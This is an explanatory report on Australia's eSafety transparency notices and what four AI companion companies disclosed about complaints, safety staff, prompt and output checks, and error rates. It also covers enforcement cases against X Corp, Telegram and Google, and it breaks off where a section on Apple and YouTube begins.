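# Requiring AI developers to measure and disclose operational safety metrics

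## What a transparency notice is and how it works

A transparency notice is a legally binding order from a regulator requiring a company to answer set questions about its safety practices by a deadline. The regulator then usually publishes a summary of the answers. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), has sent these notices to social media, messaging and gaming companies since 2022. In October 2025 it sent them to four companies that run AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner. By April 2026 it had sent 35 notices in all, according to totals in eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a staff briefing for a parliamentary budget hearing.

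Companies are required to answer because, although anyone can try out a chatbot, only the company can see how many people complained about it last month and what happened to those complaints.

### Conduct, documents and figures

A regulator can demand safe conduct, documents or figures, and many laws mix the three.

A demand for safe conduct is an order to run a service in a certain way. For example, since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required AI companion services to check users' ages so that only adults can reach the riskiest features. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches.

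Documents include safety policies and written risk assessments. Australia's new online safety law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, requires online companies to write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Australian Department of Infrastructure, 2026), also required companies to keep each assessment for at least six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request.

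Figures are numbers about what happened. The same draft lists several: how many complaints a company received, how many it never dealt with, the median time it took to resolve complaints, and how many staff moderate content.

A company can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. It can write an excellent risk assessment and then ignore it, or carry out every step in its policy without knowing whether the steps work, because nobody measured the results. Figures can show whether the steps work, but only if the company collected them at the time. eSafety's notices cover both practices and figures, so a typical answer is part description and part data.

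### Operational metrics and test scores

An operational metric is a figure about how a company keeps a running service safe. For a companion chatbot, it could be a count, such as the number of misuse reports the company received in six months. Misuse reports are messages from users, outside bodies or automated tools about harmful use of the service. The metric could also be a time, such as the median number of hours between a user's report and a moderator's decision, or a rate, such as the number of misuse reports per 100,000 monthly users. Without a denominator, here monthly users, nobody can compare a small company with a large one.

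Unlike operational metrics, a model's test scores come from before release, when developers run the model on a fixed set of prompts and score the replies. They might measure, for example, what share of 1,000 requests for self-harm instructions it refuses. The advantage of testing is that developers can do it before anyone gets hurt. But suppose the model refuses 99% of harmful prompts in testing, and users of the live service send 50,000 such prompts a month. If the test rate holds, the model complies with about 500 of them. The test result doesn't show how many harmful prompts users send, whether staff noticed any of the 500 failures, or how long they took to act. It also covers only the model, so it doesn't show whether the service has other safeguards such as filters, age checks, a report button or moderators.

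### The Basic Online Safety Expectations

Every Australian notice is based on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the safety steps that the government expects of online services. The communications minister sets them under the Online Safety Act 2021, and they took effect on 23 January 2022, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2022). Companies should take reasonable steps to make their services safe to use, keep illegal and harmful material to a minimum, give users a clear way to complain, and supply certain information when eSafety requests it.

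The Expectations cover social media, messaging, email, online games, dating services and most other websites and apps. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the services covered include some that deploy or distribute generative AI models. Section 8A of the Expectations deals specifically with generative AI.

Under section 45 of the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021), the Expectations create no duty that anyone can enforce in court. If a company falls short of them, about all eSafety can do under this part of the Act is publish a statement saying so. But failing to answer a notice carries a maximum penalty of 500 penalty units, multiplied by five for a company, which came to A$825,000 per contravention in April 2026.

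A company may lawfully fall short of the Expectations, but it must tell eSafety by how much when asked. The staff briefing describes the scheme as "about transparency rather than enforcement". The government's explanatory memorandum to the Act more bluntly describes the mechanism as "imposing reputational costs". Even the penalty for not responding is small, at one-sixtieth of the A$49.5 million maximum under the codes.

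eSafety may consider a company's answers when it judges whether the company has broken one of the enforceable codes. A company cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate it.

### One-off and periodic notices

Section 56 of the Act lets eSafety send a one-off ("non-periodic") notice, which requires a single report about a past period. Section 49 covers periodic notices, which require reports at regular intervals. In the round of periodic notices that began in July 2024, eight services had to answer the same questions every six months for two years, so that eSafety could see what had changed.

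eSafety also has a softer tool. Under section 20 of the Expectations it can request certain figures, and a company should reply within 30 days. They include the number of complaints about breaches of the service's terms of use, the time the company took to comply with each of eSafety's removal notices, and the number of active users in Australia, split into children and adults. That is a count, a time and a denominator, and it is close to a minimal set of operational metrics. No penalty follows if the company ignores the request, though eSafety can publish a statement that it did, or send a formal notice instead.

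Before sending a notice, eSafety must consider complaints it has received about the service over the previous 12 months, the service's earlier breaches of the reporting rules, weaknesses in its safety practices or terms of use, and whether it already reports to the government voluntarily. It may also consider anything else it thinks relevant. In practice it looks at how many Australians use the service and how little the company has published about safety. It generally regards four recipients as about right for a one-off round, because a larger number slows down the review of the answers, but four is few given how many chatbots are on the market. A company that objects to a notice can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, to look at it.

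### How eSafety builds the questions

A notice comes with a response template, which the company must fill in without changing it. The company must answer yes-or-no questions with yes or no, and must include every relevant tool or indicator when a question calls for all of them.

*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (Wheelahan, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, describes one such notice. On 22 February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter a notice with 31 questions about child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Each question typically began by asking for a yes, a no or a number, then asked for an explanation in further parts.

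As a hypothetical example, a notice to a companion chatbot company might ask whether it scanned for CSEA in the output of every model it used during the reporting period. If the company answered yes, the notice would ask which tools it used and whether it scanned text, images or both. If the company answered no, the notice would ask why not and what it did instead. The yes-or-no question lets eSafety compare recipients and leaves companies little room for general statements about their commitment to safety. The explanation matters because a company could answer yes whether it used a thorough system or only a keyword list.

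### The reporting period, the deadline and the limits of the duty

Each notice sets a reporting period, which must last between 6 and 24 months, and the company's answers must describe what it did during that period. Twitter's ran from 24 January 2022, the day after the Expectations took effect, to 31 January 2023.

eSafety must allow at least 28 days to respond to a one-off notice, counted from when it gives the notice. For a periodic notice, the 28 days run from the end of each reporting interval. Twitter had 35 days to respond. eSafety can also extend a deadline, and it did so twice for a 2023 notice on online hate, according to its *Responses to transparency notices* on that subject.

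Under sections 50 and 57, a company must comply "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". A company that has the requested figure must provide it, even if the figure is a trade secret or a contract with a third party forbids disclosure. If the company does not collect the figure and cannot obtain it, it should check with eSafety that other relevant data would be acceptable, then provide that instead.

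A notice does not require a company to have collected the data it is asked to report, though eSafety encourages companies to do so. If a chatbot company never logged when its moderators closed a report, it can truthfully reply that it has no median response time. Periodic notices help somewhat, since a company that could not answer in one round knows it will face the same question six months later.

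Judges have rarely had to decide how broadly to interpret "capable". Wheelahan observed that its meaning might have led to extensive argument in the X Corp case (Twitter had by then merged into X Corp) if the company had not admitted its breach.

### What eSafety publishes and what it withholds

eSafety does not publish the completed template. It writes a summary, and before doing so it invites each company to mark anything it wants to keep out and to give reasons. The company's wish does not settle the matter. eSafety leaves information out only if it falls into a recognised category and the harm from publishing it outweighs the public interest in transparency.

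The four categories are trade secrets and other commercially valuable information, business information whose release would do unreasonable damage, personal information, and information that could hamper law enforcement or public safety. The last category bears most on safety metrics. eSafety will not normally publish the specific signals a company looks for, the search terms it uses, or details of how its detection tools work and where they are weak, because offenders also read these reports. Wheelahan accepted the same argument when he kept X Corp's full answers confidential on the court file.

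Readers of a summary therefore learn that a company scans for something, and perhaps how often it finds it, but seldom learn enough to judge how well the scanning works. Summaries also take months to appear. eSafety sent the AI companion notices on 16 October 2025 and published its report on 24 March 2026, just over five months later. The lag was longer for the first periodic report, whose reporting period ended in December 2024 and whose summary came out in August 2025.

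eSafety does not test most of the answers. Companies must reply truthfully, and staff check whether a reply is complete. In April 2023 they wrote to X Corp about questions it had skipped and details it had left out. A complete answer that happens to be wrong is much harder for them to catch. After eSafety published its October 2023 report, X Corp told it that an answer about detecting livestreamed child abuse had been inaccurate, "due to an inadvertent error", and sent a new one. The correction came from the company, and it came after publication.

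eSafety does compare answers with its own investigations and with outside research when it assesses whether a company meets the Expectations, but that is a long way from inspecting the systems. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, seems to agree. In a statement marking ten years in the job she argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and called for powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

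### The notices so far

The table lists each round of notices. Most of the details come from eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* pages on CSEA and on AI services, and from the staff briefing. All the notices were one-off except the July 2024 notices.

| Notices sent | Subject | Recipients | Summary published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CSEA | Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap, Omegle | December 2022 |
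| February 2023 | CSEA | Google, Twitter (now X), TikTok, Twitch, Discord | October 2023 |
| June 2023 | Online hate | X Corp | January 2024 |
| March 2024 | Terrorism and violent extremism | Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X Corp, Telegram, Reddit | March 2025 |
| July 2024 (periodic) | CSEA, grooming, sexual extortion | Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap, WhatsApp | August 2025, February 2026, July 2026 |
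| October 2025 | AI companions: CSEA, suicide and self-harm, pornography | Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI, Nomi | March 2026 |
| April 2026 | Online games: CSEA, radicalisation, bullying, hate | Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite, Steam | Expected September 2026 |

The July 2026 date comes from eSafety's schedule and from *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse online* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reported new findings on Apple, Meta, Google and others that month. Child abuse is the most common subject on the list. Only the October 2025 round went to companies whose main product is a chatbot, although X Corp's notice about terrorism also covered its chatbot, Grok. Two recipients, X Corp and Telegram, challenged their notices in court.

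### The law that will replace these powers

The notice powers will not last much longer in their present form. The September draft of the Digital Duty of Care law repealed the part of the Act that contains the Expectations and the notices, and replaced them with a general duty to keep services safe. That duty would be enforceable, unlike the Expectations, which the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) calls "non-binding". The new part would start 12 months after the bill received royal assent, so the existing powers would run until late 2027 at the earliest. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the House of Representatives amended the bill after the draft came out, and the final wording may differ on any of these points.

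The draft renames transparency notices "transparency reports" and keeps the 28-day minimum, the 6 to 24 months and the "to the extent" qualification. Two changes matter for operational metrics. eSafety could ask for a company's performance against "specified standards, benchmarks or other metrics", whereas its questions must currently relate to the Expectations. It could also order a whole class of services to publish figures on their own websites, without sending each company a notice. The maximum penalty for not answering would rise from 500 penalty units to 6,000. The law as passed covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

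## What four AI companion companies disclosed under notice

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent one-off notices to the companies behind four AI companions: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published on 24 March 2026, summarises their answers.

Character.AI is the largest of the four. It had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia, according to eSafety's announcement of the notices. In early 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 5% had used Character.AI at some point, 1% had used Chai, and fewer than 1% had used Chub AI or Nomi. eSafety said that sending notices to these four companies did not mean it thought their services were less safe than others.

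### How eSafety designed the notices

The answers cover 1 July to 30 September 2025. (The six-month minimum for periodic notices doesn't apply to one-off notices like these.) The questions dealt with CSEA, pornography (including sexual chats with children) and self-harm (in which eSafety includes suicide and eating disorders). eSafety sorted the answers into eight themes: how companies handle harmful material, age checks, safety testing, the choice of AI models, training data, users' prompts, detecting distress in conversations, and the models' outputs. Figures are worldwide unless eSafety states otherwise.

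Character.AI had a draft notice and a list of likely questions by 17 September, according to eSafety's staff briefing *Meeting with Character.AI* (2025). Two weeks of the reporting period remained, which was enough time to find existing figures but not to collect three months of new ones.

As with most answers to its notices, eSafety did not test these answers. Inman Grant described one informal test in AMI's *‘It’s all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation’* (2025). A companion company she did not name had written back that it was blocking all Australians under 18. eSafety staff tried the service and found a guide for young people on getting around the block with a VPN, software that can hide a user's location. Chub AI described something similar in its answers to the notice. It said it had blocked explicit companions for all Australian users since July 2025, but Australians who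 searched for some of them saw a message that ended "Please use a VPN".

### Confirmed reports

eSafety asked each company how many reports it had received, from users or anyone else, that it had confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service.

| Confirmed reports, July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not in its terms | 0 |
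| CSEA | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not in its terms | 2 |

The figures in this table don't support ranking Character.AI as the most dangerous of the four and Nomi as the safest, though a parent who saw only the table might do so.

Chub AI's entries for pornography and self-harm are blank because its terms of service did not mention either subject, so its staff had no rule against which to confirm reports. A company can therefore lower its count on this measure by prohibiting less. Chub AI's 47 CSEA reports also differ from the other figures in that row because all of them concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, people or organisations with recognised expertise in spotting harmful material.

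Someone also has to read a report before the company can confirm it, and Nomi and Chub AI had nobody dedicated to that work. Before that, someone has to send the report. On a social network, a stranger who comes across an abusive post can report it, but in a private chat with a companion, the only witness is often the person who typed the prompt. Nomi's users also could not share their characters with each other.

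eSafety also did not publish how many users each company had worldwide during the period, so readers cannot calculate reports per user. Comparing categories within each company avoids this problem, but the results are hard to explain. Character.AI confirmed about one CSEA report for every two about pornography, while Chai confirmed one for every 63. Chai may have had far less CSEA on its service, its users may have been less likely to report it, or its moderators may have classified sexual chats with childlike characters as pornography. The published figures are compatible with any of these explanations.

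Because eSafety asked only about confirmed reports, the table also leaves out every report that a company rejected or never looked at.

eSafety's list of the subjects it asked about does not include response time, and none of the eight themes includes a response time for any company. This is an odd gap, because eSafety told companies in the same document to employ enough staff to respond to reports "in a reasonable timeframe". Character.AI and Chai said they removed reported images and banned the accounts responsible, but how long this took is unknown.

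### Safety staff

Character.AI reported 37 people working on trust and safety (moderation and related work) as of 30 September 2025. This included 11 contracted moderators, 5 staff moderators, 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai reported 6.5, a mix of moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Chub AI and Nomi each reported zero.

A company's terms of service can't distort these staffing numbers, but the companies seem to have counted differently. Character.AI apparently counted a half-time engineer as one person, while Chai's figure of 6.5 suggests that it added up fractions of people's time. Nomi's zero means that none of its seven staff was dedicated to safety, though the company said they spent time on it.

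eSafety acknowledged that all four companies are fairly small. It still described the numbers at Chai and Character.AI as limited, in Character.AI's case because of how many users it has.

### Checks on prompts and outputs

Each service runs on several AI models, and eSafety asked which of them had tools to detect harmful material. A tool can check the user's prompt before the model answers or the model's output before the user sees it. eSafety converted the answers into percentages of each company's models and did not publish the number of models.

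| Share of models with checks | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: new CSEA | 100% | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Prompts: self-harm | 100% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Prompts: pornography | 100% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Outputs: new CSEA | 89% | 22% | 0% | 50% |
| Outputs: self-harm | 89% | 22% | 0% | 17% or 83% |
| Outputs: pornography | 89% | 22% | 0% | 33% or 67% |

New CSEA is material that nobody has yet confirmed and added to the databases of known images, so a tool has to recognise it without a copy to compare it with.

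Some of these percentages understate how many of the relevant models had checks. Character.AI's 89% covers every model that needed an output check, because eSafety considered the other 11% out of scope. eSafety also excluded many of Chai's models, such as those that only turn text into speech. Of the remaining models, Chai had its own checks on prompts for half and on outputs for two-thirds. An outside partner ran one of Chai's models and, according to Chai, blocked harmful prompts but did not check outputs.

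The last two rows give two figures for Nomi because eSafety published conflicting ones. In one passage, eSafety reported that 17% of Nomi's models had no output check for self-harm, but in its description of the accompanying chart it gave 83%. The pornography figures conflict in the same way.

These percentages would be hard to interpret even if they were correct, because they give every model equal weight. Nomi's are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that it ran six models and that adding a check to any one of them would raise its score by 17 points. Its proprietary model was one of those that did not check prompts for self-harm or pornography. If that model handled most conversations, then most conversations had no such check, even though the table lists 50%. The share of conversations checked would have been a better measure.

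The table also counts weak and strong tools alike. Chub AI's 56% comes entirely from a list of banned words and phrases. Character.AI used both word lists and classifiers, which are models trained to sort text or images into categories. Chub AI had no tools for outputs and relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

Character.AI, Chai and Nomi used their users' conversations to train their models further, so a harmful chat that the checks miss can influence later replies. All three said they screened these conversations, though Nomi mentioned screening only for CSEA and self-harm.

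### Age checks and responses to harmful prompts

The findings about practices are easier to trust than the counts, because they only record whether a company did something. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users stating their age at sign-up. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three said they banned or suspended them.

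eSafety reported that only Character.AI directed users to support when their prompts mentioned self-harm. But Chai said that when its tools flagged such a message, a different model took over and offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety published both statements without reconciling them.

None of the four used sentiment analysis, which looks for signs of worsening mood in a user's messages. Chai said it had rejected the technique because it works poorly for fiction, where a character can be miserable when the user is not. Chai instead classified what the user was trying to do. Nomi said a well-trained language model learns to detect distress without a separate tool. eSafety did not test either argument.

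Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly prompted for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material, which eSafety did not consider an appropriate response to unlawful material. Chub AI said that when it detected CSEA images in prompts, it reported them to an enforcement authority and deleted the account. Character.AI reported known images in prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports, but did not report new material in prompts. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported CSEA to any authority.

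All four companies said they did red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Character.AI and Chai said they did this for all their models in use, while Chub AI and Nomi said they did it for only some. Chub AI made no changes as a result during the period.

### The question about error rates

eSafety asked for the error rate of every detection tool, meaning the percentage of its decisions that are wrong. It also asked for each tool's confidence score, an estimate of how likely a given decision is to be right. No company gave an error rate as a percentage.

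Chub AI said it had no error rates or confidence scores for any of its tools. Nomi said both had been available for some tools more than a year earlier, but that it no longer recorded them and did not know them for its other tools. In some cases it cited red-teaming as its way of checking. Chai rated each tool's error rate as high, medium or low. It gave no confidence scores because, it said, its systems are "often binary or heuristic-based", meaning that they give a yes or no answer or follow rules of thumb. Character.AI said its monitoring methods did not translate into an error rate or a confidence score. It said it instead measured how common harmful material is, the precision and recall of its tools, and how much its classifiers filter out.

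Nomi once had a figure and stopped keeping it, which is harder to excuse than never having had one. Chai's explanation covers only the confidence score. Staff can still count a yes-or-no tool's mistakes in a sample of messages. Presumably Chai had some basis for rating its tools high, medium or low, but eSafety published neither that basis nor the cut-offs between the ratings.

Character.AI has the best case for not giving an error rate, because it measures precision and recall, which are arguably more useful. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the tool flags. Character.AI could probably have worked out an error rate too, since all three measures normally come from people labelling a sample by hand and comparing their labels with the tool's. But eSafety's summary doesn't include values for precision or recall,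 so the public learned only that Character.AI measures them.

The table of checks does not show how well the checks work. Character.AI checks prompts on all its models and Chub AI on about half, but nobody outside the companies knows how much harmful material either company's tools miss. eSafety stated that its report "does not comment on the effectiveness of these tools".

The companies do not seem to have faced action from eSafety over these answers. The April 2026 briefing in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) lists only X Corp, Google and Telegram as companies it had acted against over their responses to notices.

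### What the companies changed

According to the April briefing, Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, 15 days before eSafety sent it the formal notice, while the two were still discussing what the Expectations require for children. eSafety sent the notice anyway because the process had already begun and Chub AI might have come back. eSafety's March 2026 press release counted the withdrawal among the changes since the companies received their notices in October, which doesn't fit these dates. The discussions may well have prompted the withdrawal, but the published figures can't have, since Chub AI had not yet reported any.

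Character.AI made the largest changes among the companies that stayed. In early 2026 it introduced age checks for Australian users and removed open-ended chat for those under 18. It also said it was developing a way to detect distress in users' messages and intervene. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reported that Inman Grant singled out the company on LinkedIn for "taking important steps to uplift its safety practices".

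Chai told eSafety that as of 8 March 2026, users in Australia could no longer chat without a paid subscription. The paywall will keep out some children, but it does not check users' ages. Chai also upgraded its system for user reports and began redirecting some harmful prompts as users sent them.

Nomi promised further age checks and said it had improved its detection of CSEA and self-harm material. It also added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject CSEA and not to encourage self-harm.

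It is unclear how much the notices contributed to the companies' changes, because enforceable codes covering the same companies took effect on 9 March 2026 and Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States over the deaths of teenagers. Almost all the changes are to the services themselves. None of the companies is on record as having started to measure error rates or response times because eSafety asked about them, although Chai's new reporting system might make measuring them easier.

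### Notices to other AI companies

The companion notices did not cover the chatbots that most children use. *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*, published by The Educator, reports that 70% of children in the same 2026 survey had used ChatGPT and 5% had used Character.AI. Assistants and companions are also less distinct in practice than on paper. Among children who had used either, eSafety found that 54% had done so for companion-type purposes, such as talking about their feelings or asking for health advice.

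eSafety has given more than one reason for leaving ChatGPT out. In October 2025 a spokesperson said that the focus was on companion tools and that no industry code would cover ChatGPT until March 2026, as Kaye (2025) reported for Reuters. The first half of that makes sense. The second is odd, because notices are based on the Expectations and not on the codes. By April 2026 the prepared answer in the eSafety briefing gave only the general criteria for choosing recipients, including the preference for about four.

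The briefing gives a different answer for Grok, which an earlier notice to X Corp about terrorism had already covered. X Corp challenged that notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety to reconsider.

According to AMI, Inman Grant said in October 2025 that large platforms could expect letters later that year. The next round of notices, in April 2026, went to four games companies instead. The briefing leaves open the possibility of more notices to companies with AI products, but there is no public record of a round for the makers of general assistants.

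eSafety has used its enforcement powers on AI services in the meantime. In January 2026 it began investigating whether xAI, which makes Grok, had complied with an enforceable industry standard, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026). In May and June 2026 it acted against two services for breaching a code's age-check rules on generative AI and pornography. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* withholds both names on public safety grounds, and none of the four companion companies appears there by name. Enforcement of this kind can force a company to change its service, but it doesn't give the public comparable figures from several companies at once, as a round of notices can.

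The Digital Duty of Care law may widen what eSafety asks about. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported that the House of Representatives extended the bill's definition of harmful material to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The October 2025 notices focused on explicit, abusive and self-harm material. eSafety also asked whether companies told users how long they had been chatting, but it published no figures on how long children spent with their companions.

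## Companies that do not answer or do not keep the figures

Nomi and Chub AI had no error rates to give eSafety. Among larger companies, X Corp left some answers blank, Telegram answered five months late, Google gave general replies to specific questions, and Apple and Google's YouTube said they had not tracked the figures or did not have them available. eSafety took X Corp to court, but it has publicly done little more than criticise companies for not tracking figures.

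### X Corp's blank and partial answers

Twitter's answers to the February 2023 notice were due on 29 March 2023. Two weeks before the deadline, the company merged into X Corp, which sent the answers on the final day. In eSafety's formal statement of the breach, *Service provider notification in relation to contravention of section 57*, Inman Grant found that X Corp had not answered 14 of the 31 questions properly. It had left some blank and given incomplete or wrong answers to others.

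According to eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*, X Corp did not report how long it took to respond to reports of child sexual exploitation, how it detected abuse in livestreams or which tools it used to find abuse material. It also did not adequately answer how many safety and public policy staff remained after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut jobs. TikTok and Twitch, which received notices on the same day, did report response times. TikTok reported a median of about five minutes for public content, and Twitch reported eight minutes.

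eSafety wrote to X Corp about the gaps on 6 April, and X Corp sent more answers on 5 May. Many of these showed, in eSafety's view, that the company had held the information all along and had therefore been capable of answering in March.

In October 2023 eSafety gave X Corp an infringement notice for A$610,500. A company that pays such a notice normally avoids being sued over the same breach. X Corp did not pay. According to eSafety, X Corp asked the Federal Court on 10 November to review eSafety's actions, and eSafety sued for a penalty on 21 December.

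X Corp mainly argued that the duty to answer had ended when Twitter, Inc., which had received eSafety's notice, merged into X Corp and ceased to exist under Nevada law. Wheelahan rejected this in October 2024. AAP's *X Corp loses court challenge over child abuse notice* quotes him as finding that X Corp had become subject to all of Twitter's liabilities, "including the regulatory obligations". eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that three judges rejected every ground of X Corp's appeal in July 2025. If X Corp had won, a foreign company might have been able to escape a notice by merging into another company before the answers were due.

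X Corp then admitted the breach and agreed with eSafety on a penalty, which Wheelahan approved on 21 May 2026. The company had to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs in three related cases. It admitted that it had not answered five questions or sub-questions and had answered parts of 11 other questions incompletely. These failures involved 14 of the 31 questions, the same number eSafety had counted in 2023.

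Even when both sides agree on a penalty, the judge has to decide whether it is appropriate. The maximum was A$687,500, so X Corp paid about 95% of it. Wheelahan accepted in the company's favour that the breach was fairly short, that it was Twitter's first notice of this kind, and that answering took a lot of time and resources because the information was sensitive and because of how the company stored its data. But he wanted a penalty large enough to deter a substantial company and not become "simply a cost of doing business".

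Oddly, the way X Corp stored its data counted in its favour. The discount was only A$37,500 for this and the other points combined, but a regulator that wants companies to keep good records would prefer judges not to be more lenient with a company whose records are hard to search.

X Corp also gained by waiting. It could have settled for A$610,500 in 2023. Instead, it paid A$750,000 plus its own legal costs, but two and a half years later. The public learned little more about child safety on Twitter from the litigation. The two sides agreed that the breach had ended on 5 May 2023, when X Corp sent its second set of answers, although eSafety had said in October 2023 that significant gaps remained.

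X Corp's answers to its next notice, about online hate, also fell short. It replied on 17 August 2023, and eSafety sent follow-up questions in September. In eSafety's *Service provider notification to X Corp* (2024), Inman Grant concluded that the company had left out required information "without adequate reason".

### Telegram's late answers

In March 2024, eSafety sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to six companies, including the messaging service Telegram. Telegram's notice also asked about child sexual exploitation and abuse. Answers were due on 6 May, but Telegram answered on 13 October, 160 days late. In February 2025, eSafety gave Telegram an infringement notice for A$957,780 (eSafety, *Australia takes enforcement action against Telegram*, 2025).

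Inman Grant said that eSafety could have asked for more, but had taken into account that Telegram became more cooperative after the deadline. eSafety probably calculated the fines for Telegram and X Corp by the day, although it has not said so. Australian law sets fines in penalty units, whose value rises over time. X Corp's A$610,500 equals 60 penalty units for each of the 37 days between its deadline and its second set of answers. At the rate that applied when Telegram's answers were late, 60 units came to A$18,780, and Telegram's A$957,780 is exactly 51 times that. Charging Telegram for all 160 days would have come to just over A$3 million.

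Telegram's delay held up the report on all the companies. eSafety published it in March 2025, ten months after the companies' answers were due, and included some of the answers Telegram sent late.

On 15 April 2025, Telegram challenged the notice in the Federal Court. According to eSafety, it argued that it was not the "provider" of the Telegram app under the Act, and that eSafety had not properly "given" it the notice. Like X Corp, it disputed which company had to answer and did not argue that the questions were unreasonable or impossible to answer. AI developers often have several legal entities for research, products and overseas sales, so a regulator that sends one of them a notice could face the same argument.

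Telegram later dropped the case, and eSafety said it was considering its options for enforcing the notice. In late July 2026, eSafety sued Telegram over a separate matter. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), that case alleges that Telegram broke an industry standard by failing to investigate and remove pro-terror material and failing to tell users what it had done about their reports. Telegram's late answers do not seem to have led to a court penalty so far.

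### The maximum penalty today

The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice was A$825,000 in April 2026 and is probably a little higher now. Published figures differ mainly because the value of a penalty unit keeps changing. The penalty is based on the value in force when the company broke the law.

| Date of the contravention | Penalty unit | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2023 | A$275 | A$687,500 |
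| July 2023 to early November 2024 | A$313 | A$782,500 |
| From 7 November 2024 | A$330 | A$825,000 |

The government adjusts the unit for inflation every three years, and an adjustment was due on 1 July 2026.

Telegram's infringement notice was larger than the A$782,500 maximum for a single contravention at the time, which makes sense if eSafety treated each late day as a separate contravention. In X Corp's case, the two sides agreed that a single maximum penalty applied to all 37 days.

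The 6,000 penalty units in the September draft of the Digital Duty of Care law would come to A$9.9 million at the April 2026 rate if the fivefold multiplier for companies still applied.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Much larger maximum penalties do not guarantee answers. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, one for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content on its site and one for its worldwide revenue. Ofcom added £100 a day for up to 60 days, so 4chan could owe at most £26,000 under this decision.

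4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court that August, arguing that British law could not bind an American company with no presence in Britain. Its lawyer said it would not pay. X Corp and Telegram disputed details of their notices, but 4chan rejected the regulator's authority. A company with no staff or assets in a country has little reason to fear a fine there, however high the maximum. Regulators must then use other measures, such as asking a court to order internet providers to block the site.

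AI companion companies can leave a country more easily than the largest AI developers, which have offices and paying business customers in most rich countries. Chub AI could leave Australia before its notice arrived, but Google is unlikely to leave.

### Google's generic answers

Google, unlike 4chan, replied to its notice, which eSafety sent in February 2023. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) found that some of Google's answers were irrelevant, or generic where eSafety had asked for something specific. Elsewhere, Google gave a single answer for several services when eSafety had asked about each one.

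Combined answers can hide differences between services. Google's answers covered YouTube, Gmail, Drive, Chat, Meet and Messages, among others, and its safeguards varied between them. For example, it scanned for known abuse images on Drive but not on Meet or Messages. If one service handled 9,900 reports with a median response time of ten minutes, and another handled 100 reports that each took three days, the combined median would be close to ten minutes and readers would not notice the slow service. An AI developer could hide similar differences by giving a single figure for its own chatbot and the model access it sells to other businesses.

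Google told eSafety that it could not produce some of the information in the time available. It had not asked for more time or for clarification, though eSafety had granted extensions to companies that asked. When eSafety followed up, Google supplied several of the missing answers.

Google received a formal warning but no fine. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (3 October 2023) states that Google broke section 57 of the Act by not adequately answering specific questions when it was able to, and tells the company not to break it again.

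Google replied that the warning concerned only a small number of its 43 answers and was not about any failure to tackle child abuse material, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Fines X $600,000*. That is a reasonable point, and eSafety itself considered X Corp's failures more serious. But generic answers are harder to notice than blank ones, because a reader can easily miss that a fluent paragraph about a company's commitment to child safety contains no number.

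In 2023, Google did not disclose, among other figures, how long it took to respond to user reports of child sexual exploitation material. Inman Grant said at the time that if X Corp and Google could not answer such questions, they either feared how the answers would look or needed "better systems to scrutinise their own operations". She called both possibilities concerning.

### Apple's and YouTube's untracked figures

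In July 2024, eSafety asked Apple and Google about response times again, in the first round of periodic notices. Their answers appear in eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025).

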